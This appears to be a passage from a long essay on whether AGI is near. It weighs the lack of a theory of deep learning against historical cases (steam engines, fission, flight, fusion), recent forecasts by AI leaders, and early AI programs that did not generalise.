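The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. After enough repetitions on a large body of text, the network can translate, explain jokes and write software. Engineers understand each part of the training procedure but cannot explain in any detail how the finished network does these things. One reader had already given the short answer, "You can build things you don't understand," in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, when a LessWrong discussion group reread Yudkowsky's posts a few years after they appeared.

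Yudkowsky was right that resemblance to a brain was weak evidence in 2008, since most networks that resembled one did nothing remarkable. But his prediction about what builders would need to know has done badly, at least for the wide range of intellectual work that language models now do. He had not held it consistently. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson in December 2008, he described the default outcome as a dangerous AI "built by researchers with shallow insights", and treated deep insight as a requirement only for safe AI. In 2023 he told a TED audience that nobody understood how modern AI systems worked, and guessed that something smarter than humanity might need no more than two further breakthroughs the size of the transformer.

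The word "emergence" has returned as well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) examines the claim that certain abilities arise suddenly and unexpectedly as models and their training data grow. Yudkowsky's objection to the word still applies whether or not the jumps are real, because calling an ability "emergent" describes researchers' surprise at it without helping them predict which ability will come next.

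### AIXI, a theory without a machine

Theories of general intelligence do exist, and the best known is completely mathematical. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent called AIXI, and in 2007 he and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published a measure of intelligence to go with it. They had collected dozens of informal definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula, the intelligence of an agent π is

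Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent π is any rule that chooses each action based on everything observed so far. An environment μ is a program that receives each action and returns an observation and a reward, as a video game returns a picture and a score. The set E contains every environment that a computer could run and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

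K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some agreed computer. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, so success in the simpler one counts about a thousand times as much. The weighting expresses Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, and keeps the infinite sum finite.

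AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. At each step it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. It calculates how much reward each possible course of action would bring under each program, averages the results using those weights, and takes the best action.

Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With a few extra lines, it could search through all possible environments in order and output the first whose complexity exceeded a million bits. Then a program of little more than 10,000 bits would have produced something that no program shorter than a million bits can produce, which is a contradiction. Running all the short programs to see what they produce doesn't help, because no general method can tell which of them will never finish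 (the halting problem).

Researchers have built approximations of AIXI. Hutter's own version considers only programs up to a fixed length *l* and lets each run for a fixed time, but the computation still grows in proportion to 2^*l*, which for programs of 1,000 bits is about 10³⁰¹. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues made a version that needed much less computation and learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man. Legg and Veness later estimated Υ for simple agents by testing them on randomly generated programs. The score depends on the choice of computer that defines K, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice can make AIXI behave badly.

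Deutsch would not accept AIXI as a theory of intelligence. He says that thinking of an AGI as a machine for turning experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas is like trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours. Even if AIXI is such a theory, it has contributed little to the design of the systems that now do intellectual work. It describes what an ideal agent would do with unlimited computation, but engineers need to know what to do with a limited amount. So a theory of intelligence can be precise and general but still nearly useless for deciding whether AGI is close.

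### The alchemy dispute

Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, works by contrast, but nobody has a full theory of it. In December 2017 this became a public quarrel at NIPS, the main conference on neural networks. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, was accepting an award for a ten-year-old paper when he told the audience that "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that the field was accumulating tricks that worked but that few people understood. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made the same comparison about AI in 1965.

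LeCun, then at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the computer preceded computer science. He said that criticising engineers for lacking a theory was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot".

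He also gave an example from his own field. Mathematicians could not guarantee that training a neural network would lead to a good solution, because its error surface may have many valleys. He wrote that researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods that came with proofs, although the networks had worked well in many situations. Their demand for theory led them away from the method that later succeeded.

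In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed with LeCun that alchemical approaches were important and that they "speed us up". He said the problem was teaching. Experts had built up intuitions that newcomers could not acquire, and he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would pass them on. Some years later, VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* reported that Sutskever, one of the method's most successful practitioners, had made the same comparison.

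### What the steam engine shows

LeCun's best-known example holds up well. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712. In 1769, Watt patented his separate condenser, which saved most of the heat that Newcomen's design wasted. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of heat engines in 1824, and physicists completed the basic laws of thermodynamics only in the 1850s. By then, engineers had increased the work they got from a given amount of coal more than tenfold, mostly by experiment and measurement.

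However, engineers had several pieces of relevant theory a century before they had the general theory. Newcomen's engine condensed steam to create a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down. Experimenters had discovered how strong that pressure is in the 1640s and 1650s. Watt measured how much heat steam absorbs and releases, and learned from the chemist Joseph Black why the amount was so large.

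LeCun's examples of radio and the computer are weaker, because in both cases he picked a theory that followed the device and passed over one that preceded it. He pairs radio with information theory, which did come later, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves in the 1860s, two decades before anyone produced them. Turing published the theory of a universal computing machine in 1936, before any electronic computer existed.

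Carnot's theory also did something that experiment had not. It showed that no heat engine, whatever its design, can turn more than a certain fraction of its heat into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with its boiler at 100°C and its condenser at 40°C cannot exceed 1 − 313/373, or about 16 percent. With the boiler at 200°C, the limit rises to about 34 percent. An engineer could now see how much room for improvement was left and that the way to get more was a hotter boiler. Nobody has anything like this for AI. No formula gives the greatest ability that a network of a certain size could have, so neither an advocate nor a critic can calculate how far current methods are from their limit.

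The steam engine is a poor precedent for a claim about AGI in one respect. Engineers who have working techniques but no theory can be confident of results like those they already have, but much less confident of a different kind of result. Watt's critics could watch an engine pump water, so the lack of a theory gave them no reason to doubt that steam could do that. It would have given them some reason to doubt that steam could carry people across the Atlantic by air. The alchemists are a counterexample to LeCun's list. They also had useful techniques and no theory, but their skill in distilling acids did not mean they were close to making gold, which requires changing atomic nuclei, something no chemical process can do.

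How the objection applies to language models depends on whether general intelligence would take only more of what they already do. In 2017 neural networks could recognise images, transcribe speech and translate, and the step to AGI looked very large. The step is smaller now that a single model can work across most subjects people write about.

### What theory explains now

The theory has improved since the quarrel. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and twelve other theorists (2026) predict a "learning mechanics" that will describe training as physics describes moving bodies. They point out that researchers know the exact rule by which a network learns and can record every weight at every step, which few other sciences can match. Training is still hard to explain because so many parts interact.

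One of their best examples concerns the learning rate η. Training can be pictured as a walk downhill into a valley, where height is the error. If the valley has curvature *h*, one step takes the walker from position *x*, measured from the bottom, to *x* × (1 − η*h*). With η = 0.1 and *h* = 15, the factor is −0.5, so the walker overshoots but ends up half as far away. With *h* = 25, it is −1.5, and each step takes the walker further from the bottom. This happens whenever *h* exceeds 2/η, which here is 20.

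Training ought to fail wherever the landscape is more sharply curved than that. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when networks train on all their data at once, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there, while the error continues to fall. Theorists later worked out that training survives because the bouncing from side to side pushes the weights towards flatter parts of the landscape, which lowers the curvature. Equations based on this idea now predict the path of training closely, but nobody can explain quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

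Another theoretical result helps developers choose the learning rate for a very large model, where searching for it directly is expensive. The best rate normally changes with the network's width, meaning the number of artificial neurons in each layer. Greg Yang and colleagues studied networks of infinite width and worked out how to scale the starting weights and learning rates so that the best setting stays almost the same as the width changes. A developer can then find it on a small model and use it on a large one. This is a prediction about a system that nobody has built yet, though the theory doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

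Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science". By their account, theorists can solve simplified networks but have no general solution for the ones people use. Theorists do not know why some training algorithms work better than others for language models, or how to define the "features" that a network learns. They also cannot derive the numbers in scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and computing power.

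Simon and colleagues answer sceptics who think that a theory of how networks learn would have appeared by now if there were one. They reply that major sciences usually took several decades to develop, and that deep learning has only recently been successful enough to give theorists good material. They hope to see ten open problems solved within the next decade. But even solving all ten would not satisfy Deutsch, because a theory of how networks learn could be finished while nobody had a theory of what makes a system intelligent. Simon and colleagues compare their own subject to physics, and place a model's capabilities and goals at the level of psychology, the furthest from their own.

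### Finding, predicting and guaranteeing

People want a theory of intelligence for several purposes, and a working method serves only some of them. Engineers may need a theory to find a method, and Deutsch, Larson and, in 2008, Yudkowsky all thought AI was stuck because it lacked one. Trial and error has found a method for the work that language models already do, so the objection no longer applies to that work. It still applies to any ability that current methods cannot produce. If Sutskever is right that learning as people do requires new ideas, a forecaster who can't say what they are has little basis for predicting a date. Those ideas may still come from experiment, as the transformer did.

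A theory could also predict whether a method will work before anyone tries it. The objection still largely holds on this point. Theory can now help developers choose a learning rate for a model that does not exist yet, but it cannot predict whether that model will be able to run a company or do original science. Anyone who says that the next few models will amount to AGI is extrapolating from earlier models, and should be less confident than someone who could derive the result. Critics have the same difficulty, since nobody can derive a limit on what larger models will do either. The lack of a theory therefore widens the range of reasonable dates for AGI in both directions.

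The lack of a theory was also stronger evidence against the claim in 2012, when Deutsch wrote, than it is now. AGI's advocates had no program that could hold a sensible conversation and little to point to except the brain, so a theory would have been one of the few possible signs that they were on the right path. Now they can point to the performance of today's systems. Dismissing that performance requires showing that it is misleading or will stop improving, and the lack of a theory doesn't show either of those things.

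The demand for a theory is most justified when people want a guarantee. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a contribution to the alchemy dispute, compares machine learning with cryptography before Claude Shannon, Diffie and Hellman made it a science. A cipher can work perfectly in daily use and still be worthless, because it has to resist an enemy who is looking for any weakness its users missed. Similarly, steam boilers went on exploding long after engines were reliable enough to be profitable. In 1865, an explosion on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people.

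Yudkowsky made this distinction in 2008 in *Failure By Affective Analogy*, where he held designers to a higher standard for an AI's friendliness than for its ability to work at all. Nobody can meet that standard for current models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, quotes the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao as saying in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also acknowledged this. Tests can show how a model behaves in situations the testers thought of, but cannot guarantee how it will behave in others. That is a strong reason for caution about building AGI, but it would delay AGI only if developers or governments refused to go ahead without a guarantee.

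## From scientific feasibility to a working machine: fission, flight and fusion

Disputes about whether AGI is near are often about how much of the scientific groundwork is done. For some technologies, people understood a good deal before they had a machine, though steam engines worked before anyone could explain them. A technology is scientifically feasible when known facts show that it can be made to work, even if nobody can build it yet. Engineering progress means building, enlarging and making reliable something whose working principle is already known. Engineers can often predict roughly when they will make progress, but a date for a missing discovery is closer to a guess.

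### Fission, 1933 to 1942

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so. The year before, his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each proton carried about half a million electronvolts and each split released about 17 million, but nearly all the protons missed. Even if one in a million had hit, the experiment would have used about 30,000 times as much energy as it released, and the actual hit rate was far lower.

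Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in the next day's *Times* and thought of a way round the problem. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a single neutron could lead to two reactions, then four, then eight, and nobody would have to supply the energy for each. Szilard did not know which element would do this. No known reaction behaved that way, but physicists had hardly begun to fire neutrons at nuclei, so a sceptic had no grounds for saying that none would be found.

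For the next five years the sceptic's case grew stronger. Szilard tried one element after another without success, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, to suggest withdrawing it. Days earlier, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found barium in uranium after bombarding it with neutrons. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing about 200 million electronvolts. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been bombarding uranium since 1934 and had mistaken the fragments for new, heavier elements.

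Fission released plenty of energy, but a chain reaction also needed spare neutrons, which nobody had yet detected. Szilard later recalled that early in 1939 Fermi, by then in New York, called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten percent. His estimate was defensible, given the missing measurement. By the spring, teams in Paris and New York had detected the neutrons and estimated that each fission released about two to three and a half. The modern figure is about 2.4.

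From then on, physicists could describe the remaining distance with one number, the reproduction factor:

k = neutrons in one generation / neutrons in the generation before

The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The 2.4 neutrons from a fission do not guarantee a k above 1, because some escape and others are absorbed by atoms that do not split. Niels Bohr had realised that slow neutrons split mainly uranium-235, a rare form that makes up only one in 140 uranium atoms. He thought that separating enough of it for a bomb would take the efforts of a whole country. A sceptic in 1939 could therefore fairly say that natural uranium might never sustain a reaction and that separating uranium-235 was impossibly expensive.

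Fermi and Szilard planned to embed natural uranium in graphite, which slows neutrons and so makes them more likely to split uranium-235. Szilard pressed manufacturers for graphite free of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and got a figure that was too high, apparently because of impurities. The German project turned to heavy water and never achieved a chain reaction.

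An early pile of uranium and graphite at Columbia University in 1941 had a k of about 0.87. At that rate, 100 neutrons dwindle to about 25 after ten generations. Closing the gap now required purer materials, better spacing and a larger pile, and by the summer of 1942 measurements on test piles implied that a large enough one would exceed 1. A sceptic could still doubt the cost or the schedule, but had little reason to doubt that a chain reaction was possible. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago ran a pile with more than 300 tonnes of graphite at a k of about 1.0006, producing half a watt. The first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in 1954 at Obninsk in the Soviet Union.

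### Flight, 1901 to 1903

The astronomer Simon Newcomb published a case against flying machines in October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. He pointed out that doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its wing area by four but its weight by eight, so a large machine would be harder to lift than a small one. He also asked how a pilot could land, since an aeroplane falls if it stops in the air.

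The scaling argument is correct but incomplete, because lift also depends on speed:

lift = constant × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The coefficient depends on the wing's shape and angle. A machine of twice the size needs twice the lift from each square metre of wing, which it gets by flying about 41 percent faster. Engines were improving quickly enough to make this possible. Newcomb had stronger evidence about the machines themselves. Samuel Langley had government money and a good engine, but his full-sized aircraft had crashed into the Potomac that same month. However, Wilbur Wright had already told American engineers, in lectures in 1901 and 1903, about gliders that he and his brother Orville could control.

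Wilbur himself told Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, as he recalled in a 1908 speech. Their glider that summer had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested up to 200 wing shapes and found that the accepted value of a constant used to calculate lift was about 50 percent too high. Their 1902 glider, based on the new figures, made hundreds of successful flights. They still had to make an engine and propellers, but they knew roughly how much thrust they needed. On 17 December 1903, Wilbur flew their powered machine for 59 seconds.

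### Fusion, 1952 to the present

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as the Sun does. Rutherford helped to produce it in a laboratory in 1934, and on 1 November 1952 the United States tested a fusion device that exploded with the force of about ten million tonnes of TNT. The test showed that people could release fusion energy on a large scale. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades.

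Fusion researchers have had a numerical target for almost as long as fission researchers had one. The British engineer John Lawson worked out in the 1950s how dense, hot and long-lasting the fuel must be. For the easiest fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, a common version of the target is

density × temperature × confinement time ≈ 3 × 10²¹

with density in particles per cubic metre, temperature in thousands of electronvolts and time in seconds. At a density of 10²⁰ and a temperature of 15, or about 170 million degrees, the fuel must keep its heat for two seconds. Early machines fell short by many orders of magnitude, because hot fuel turned out to escape from magnetic fields in ways that nobody had foreseen.

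In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a capsule of fuel and got 3.15 megajoules from the fusion. By April 2025 its best shot had yielded 8.6 megajoules, but that is only about 3 percent of the roughly 300 megajoules the lasers draw from the grid for each shot. No fusion power station exists, and ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France, will not generate electricity. It is due to begin full fusion experiments in 2039, under a schedule announced in 2024.

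The hydrogen bomb was only partial evidence that a fusion power station could work, because a power station has to hold its fuel together and a bomb doesn't. Progress also depended on money. In 1976 American officials drew up plans that would have produced a demonstration reactor between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget, and warned that at the lowest level of funding there would never be one. Funding later fell below even that level. Fusion took seventy years to go from a proof of feasibility to the first energy gain in a laboratory, but fewer people and less money might account for part of the delay.

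As an existence proof, the brain stands to AGI roughly as the Sun stands to fusion power.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky used the stories of Fermi and Wilbur Wright to argue that experts can sincerely think a technology is decades away shortly before it arrives. He was answering people who wanted to put off work on AI safety until AGI was visibly close.

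The title refers to an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reported the smoke 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they were sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that people are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm gets them out of a building because it makes leaving socially safe, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. He expected the only signs of AGI to be ones that people could always dispute, like the smoke.

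He gave several reasons. A researcher who cannot see how to do something feels much the same two years before the breakthrough as fifty years before. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, but everyone else estimates it from what they know themselves. Researchers also judge difficulty by their current tools, which improve over time.

At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel that had mostly agreed AGI was far off to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and getting 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. An unexpected advance on Winograd schemas came within months, though it fell short of 80 percent. Yudkowsky inferred that the panel's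 confidence about the distant future did not come from any model of progress.

Yudkowsky's two historical examples are weaker than they seem. Wilbur Wright said flight was fifty years away after a bad summer, and within a few months he and Orville were collecting the decisive data. Yudkowsky describes Fermi in 1939 as 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The arithmetic is right, but the wording makes a provisional estimate sound like a settled opinion. Fermi was then working on the missing measurement, and he changed his mind when the result came in.

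Other experts saw fission coming, and some raised an alarm. In August 1939, more than three years before the Chicago reactor, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted with Szilard, which said it was "almost certain" that a chain reaction could be achieved "in the immediate future". The essay is more convincing about outsiders. Allied physicists stopped publishing work on fission in 1940, and most of the world learned of the result from Hiroshima. Many people doubted the Wrights until Wilbur flew in public in France in 1908.

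The examples also suffer from selection bias. Suppose experts describe 100 technologies as decades away, and five of them arrive within five years. People will retell the five as stories about mistaken experts and rarely mention the other 95. Yet in this example, a technology that experts call distant has only a 5 percent chance of arriving that soon. Cases where experts were too optimistic are also easy to forget. Between 1946 and 1961, the United States spent about a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. The physical principle was sound, but the program never produced an aircraft that flew under nuclear power.

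An early arrival also doesn't always show that the forecast was bad. If a missing discovery has a 2 percent chance of being made in any given year, the average wait is fifty years no matter how long people have already been looking, and the chance that it comes within two years is about 4 percent. An expert who knew these odds would say "about fifty years" every year, including the year before the discovery. It is therefore sensible to ask forecasters for the whole range of dates, not only the average.

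Yudkowsky's main point, which the objections don't refute, was that "I don't see how to do it" is compatible with many dates, not that a breakthrough arrives in two years whenever experts say fifty. Experts would very probably say they don't see how to do it fifty years before a breakthrough, and quite probably two years before one as well, so the likelihood ratio is not far from 1. But that applies only while a discovery is missing. Once Fermi could measure k, the neutron multiplication factor, he had much better evidence about how far he had to go than a feeling of difficulty.

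### Whether AGI needs another discovery

In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. This amounts to saying that the science is solved and the rest is engineering. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied the next day, in *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem*, that models were still unreliable on problems unlike those they had trained on. For example, OpenAI's o1 had done about 30 percent worse on university competition problems after researchers made small changes such as renaming the variables. Marcus also complained that models invented facts and had poor common sense, and wrote that none of these faults had a "principled" solution.

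The mathematical example is already out of date, since models can now prove new theorems. The demand for a principled solution is a version of the objection from theory, and the steam engine shows that engineers can fix a fault without knowing the principle behind it. Still, Marcus had a fair point about the burden of proof. Altman had no working AGI to show, and no measurement, such as a k just below 1, that an outsider could use to check whether his confidence was justified.

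A year later, two of the field's best-known researchers said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AGI still required new discoveries. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called current systems "nowhere near" AGI. He gave AGI a 50 percent chance within the decade, though not with models built exactly like today's, and said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". He said current systems could not learn continuously or from just a few examples, and needed better long-term memory, reasoning and planning. He set a high standard for AGI, requiring all human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. In an interview with CMSWire he made the same remark about breakthroughs, but also saw "plenty of headroom" in existing techniques.

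LeCun went further at Davos, repeating his view that LLMs would never reach human-level intelligence. He argued that they had succeeded because "language is easy", whereas the physical world is hard, which is why people have no domestic robots. An agent that cannot predict the consequences of its actions cannot plan, and he thinks such predictions require a model of the world learned from something richer than text. He had left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is trying to build such a model from video. If AGI means doing most intellectual work, the lack of domestic robots isn't a strong objection, since a system could do that work without being able to clear a table. The argument about planning still applies, because running a project or an experiment also requires predicting the consequences of actions.

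In February 2026, Altman told student programmers at TreeHacks, a Stanford hackathon, that he would bet there was another architecture to find, as large an advance on the transformer as the transformer had been on the LSTM, an earlier kind of network for handling text. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus interpreted this as an admission that larger versions of current models would not reach AGI, and as a retreat from the claim of January 2025.

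The rest of the talk does not support that reading. One of Marcus's readers, who had watched all of it, pointed out that Altman was answering a question about which area of AI research was now undervalued but about to take off, as OpenAI was in 2016. Altman suggested looking for a new architecture, and added that models were finally smart enough to help with the search. He was recommending a research topic, and did not say that AGI depended on it. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that in the same talk he predicted AGI would exist by the time students then in their second year graduated, normally in 2028. Marcus is right that Altman did not claim to have found the architecture. But expecting a better design does not imply that the present one will fail, just as Newcomen's engine could pump water before Watt's condenser improved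 on it.

Altman has since called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term", in a podcast shortly before OpenAI released its model Astra in September (Hermes, 2026, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly disagreed within days. He told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The test for a chain reaction in the Chicago pile, whether k had passed 1, left no room for such differences of opinion.

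Hassabis has shortened his estimate the most. At Davos he put AGI five to ten years away. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, his estimate was three to five years by June, and in October he told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was two to three. He kept his demanding definition of AGI. The report links the shorter estimate partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also leads. In January he had said that AI still lacked, among other things, the ability to learn continuously or from a few examples. Better predictions of how proteins bind to drugs are weak evidence that a model will soon have these abilities.

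His phrase "one or two more breakthroughs" covers very different forecasts. Suppose researchers have a 20 percent chance of making a breakthrough each year, and never make more than one a year. If AGI needs one, the chance of having it within three years is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. If it needs two, the chance falls to about 10 percent. If the known techniques turn out to be enough, the date depends on how fast companies can build.

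Hassabis has also proposed a test for the hardest part of his definition. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, the test is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Passing would be very strong evidence that the system could make fundamental discoveries, but almost every human would fail, so a failure would show little about AGI in the ordinary sense.

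### Signs of a passage from science to engineering

The histories of fission, flight and fusion suggest some signs to look for when judging whether a working machine is near. No single sign is sufficient, as fusion shows, but together they distinguish the Chicago project of 1942 from Szilard's idea of 1933.

| Sign | Fission in 1942 | Fusion now | AI now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable threshold for success | k = 1 | Lawson's target for density, temperature and time | None that people agree on |
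| A small device that does the essential thing | The half-watt pile in Chicago | Laser shots that last a fraction of a second | Models that do many kinds of intellectual work, though perhaps not the essential kinds |
| Separate teams with similar results | Neutron measurements in Paris and New York | One laboratory with a net gain by 2025 | Comparable models from several companies |
| Known ways to make it better | Purer materials and a larger pile | Better lasers, magnets and fuel capsules | More computing power, data and training |
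| Agreement on the principle | Almost complete among those involved | Wide, with doubts about cost | None |

AI clearly shows the third sign, because several teams can make similar systems. In the week that OpenAI released Astra, Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models, so the method does not depend on one laboratory's luck or secret. AI also shows the fourth sign, because models improve measurably as developers use more computing power. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, in its largest training run so far. Building and improving language models is therefore an engineering problem, though much research remains.

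Whether building AGI is one depends on the other signs. Altman told the Stanford students that the early success of larger models had felt like "discovering a new law of physics". Such a law would be more useful to forecasters if it came with a threshold. Fermi knew that 0.87 was too low and 1 was enough, but nobody knows how low a language model's error must fall for the model to count as AGI.

Spending is a poor substitute for a proven principle. Reuters reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to burn through about $115 billion by 2029, so AI is unlikely to suffer the shortage of money that slowed fusion. Large budgets can greatly speed up engineering once the principle is established. When President Kennedy promised in 1961 to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, rockets already worked, and the landing came in 1969. But investors and governments also fund projects that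 turn out not to work, such as the nuclear aircraft.

People still disagree about whether the leading approach to AGI can work in principle, whereas Fermi's colleagues in the autumn of 1942 were arguing about practical questions, such as the purity of graphite and whether it was safe to run a reactor in the middle of Chicago. LeCun thinks the approach cannot work at all, Hassabis thought in January that it needed one or two additions, and Brockman thinks it has already succeeded. They disagree partly because they define AGI differently. The rest of the disagreement would narrow if a model learned a new job over several months, as an employee does, and kept what it had learned. Such a model would have one of the abilities that Hassabis found missing, and it would weaken LeCun's claim that language models cannot acquire them.

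## Early AI programs that worked but did not generalise

Between the late 1950s and the 1980s, researchers wrote programs that proved theorems, discussed toy blocks in English and checked customers' orders for computers. Some researchers, including Simon and Minsky, expected general intelligence within a generation, but none of these programs developed into it.

### Three programs and where they stopped

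Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s. It compared its current position with its goal, picked out a difference, and looked up an operation that reduced differences of that kind. If the operation did not fit the current position, GPS treated making it fit as a smaller problem and worked on that in the same way. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis.

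*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, an online summary, gives an example in which GPS has to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". R is on the wrong side, so GPS swaps the two halves. The part in brackets still has "if" where the goal has "or". GPS rejects one rule because applying it would be no easier than solving the current problem. A second rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", and swapping P and Q then produces the goal.

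GPS also solved the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, and by 1969 it had handled eleven kinds of task. But for each one, a person had to describe the objects and the permitted operations, and say which operations reduced which differences. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, found the same reliance on people in Newell, Shaw and Simon's attempt to write a program that could plan. The program would first solve a simplified problem that left out minor details, but the programmers had decided which details were minor by labelling eight of the twelve rules of logic "essential" and four "inessential". They had therefore done a large part of the problem-solving themselves by working out what mattered.

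SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd finished at MIT in the early 1970s, held conversations in English about a simulated table top with coloured blocks on it. It carried out commands, queried those that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about where the blocks were and had been, as the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill describes in the opening survey of Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). It combined an analysis of grammar with a complete record of the table. For example, the command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean that a blue pyramid already on a block should go in the box, or that the blue pyramid should go on a block that is in the box. If no blue pyramid was on a block, SHRDLU could rule out the first reading by checking its record.

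Winograd's program SHRDLU worked because he could give it every relevant fact about its world of blocks. Even so, Lighthill noted that it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks. Nobody could write down every relevant fact for conversations about medicine or politics.

The builders of expert systems gave up generality on purpose. They interviewed specialists and wrote down what they learned as rules for what to conclude under certain conditions. DENDRAL, for example, took measurements of a molecule's fragments and listed the molecule's possible structures, starting with the most plausible. R1 configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of past AI forecasts. The chemical company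 DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development.

Such a system could not handle problems its rules did not cover. MYCIN, a Stanford program, advised doctors on bacterial infections. In 1984 the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that if told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the gut, it would recommend only two weeks of an antibiotic. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of fluid loss first, and MYCIN had no rules about fluid loss.

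### The combinatorial explosion

The same arithmetic helps explain why all three programs worked but did not generalise. If a program has ten choices at each step of a problem, five steps give 10⁵, or 100,000, possible sequences, and twenty steps give 10²⁰. The table shows how long a computer checking a million sequences a second would take to try them all. The last column assumes that a rule of thumb, or heuristic, has correctly ruled out seven of the ten choices at every step.

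| Steps | Ten choices per step | Three choices per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 seconds | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 20 | About 3 million years | About an hour |
| 40 | About 3 × 10²⁶ years | About 390,000 years |

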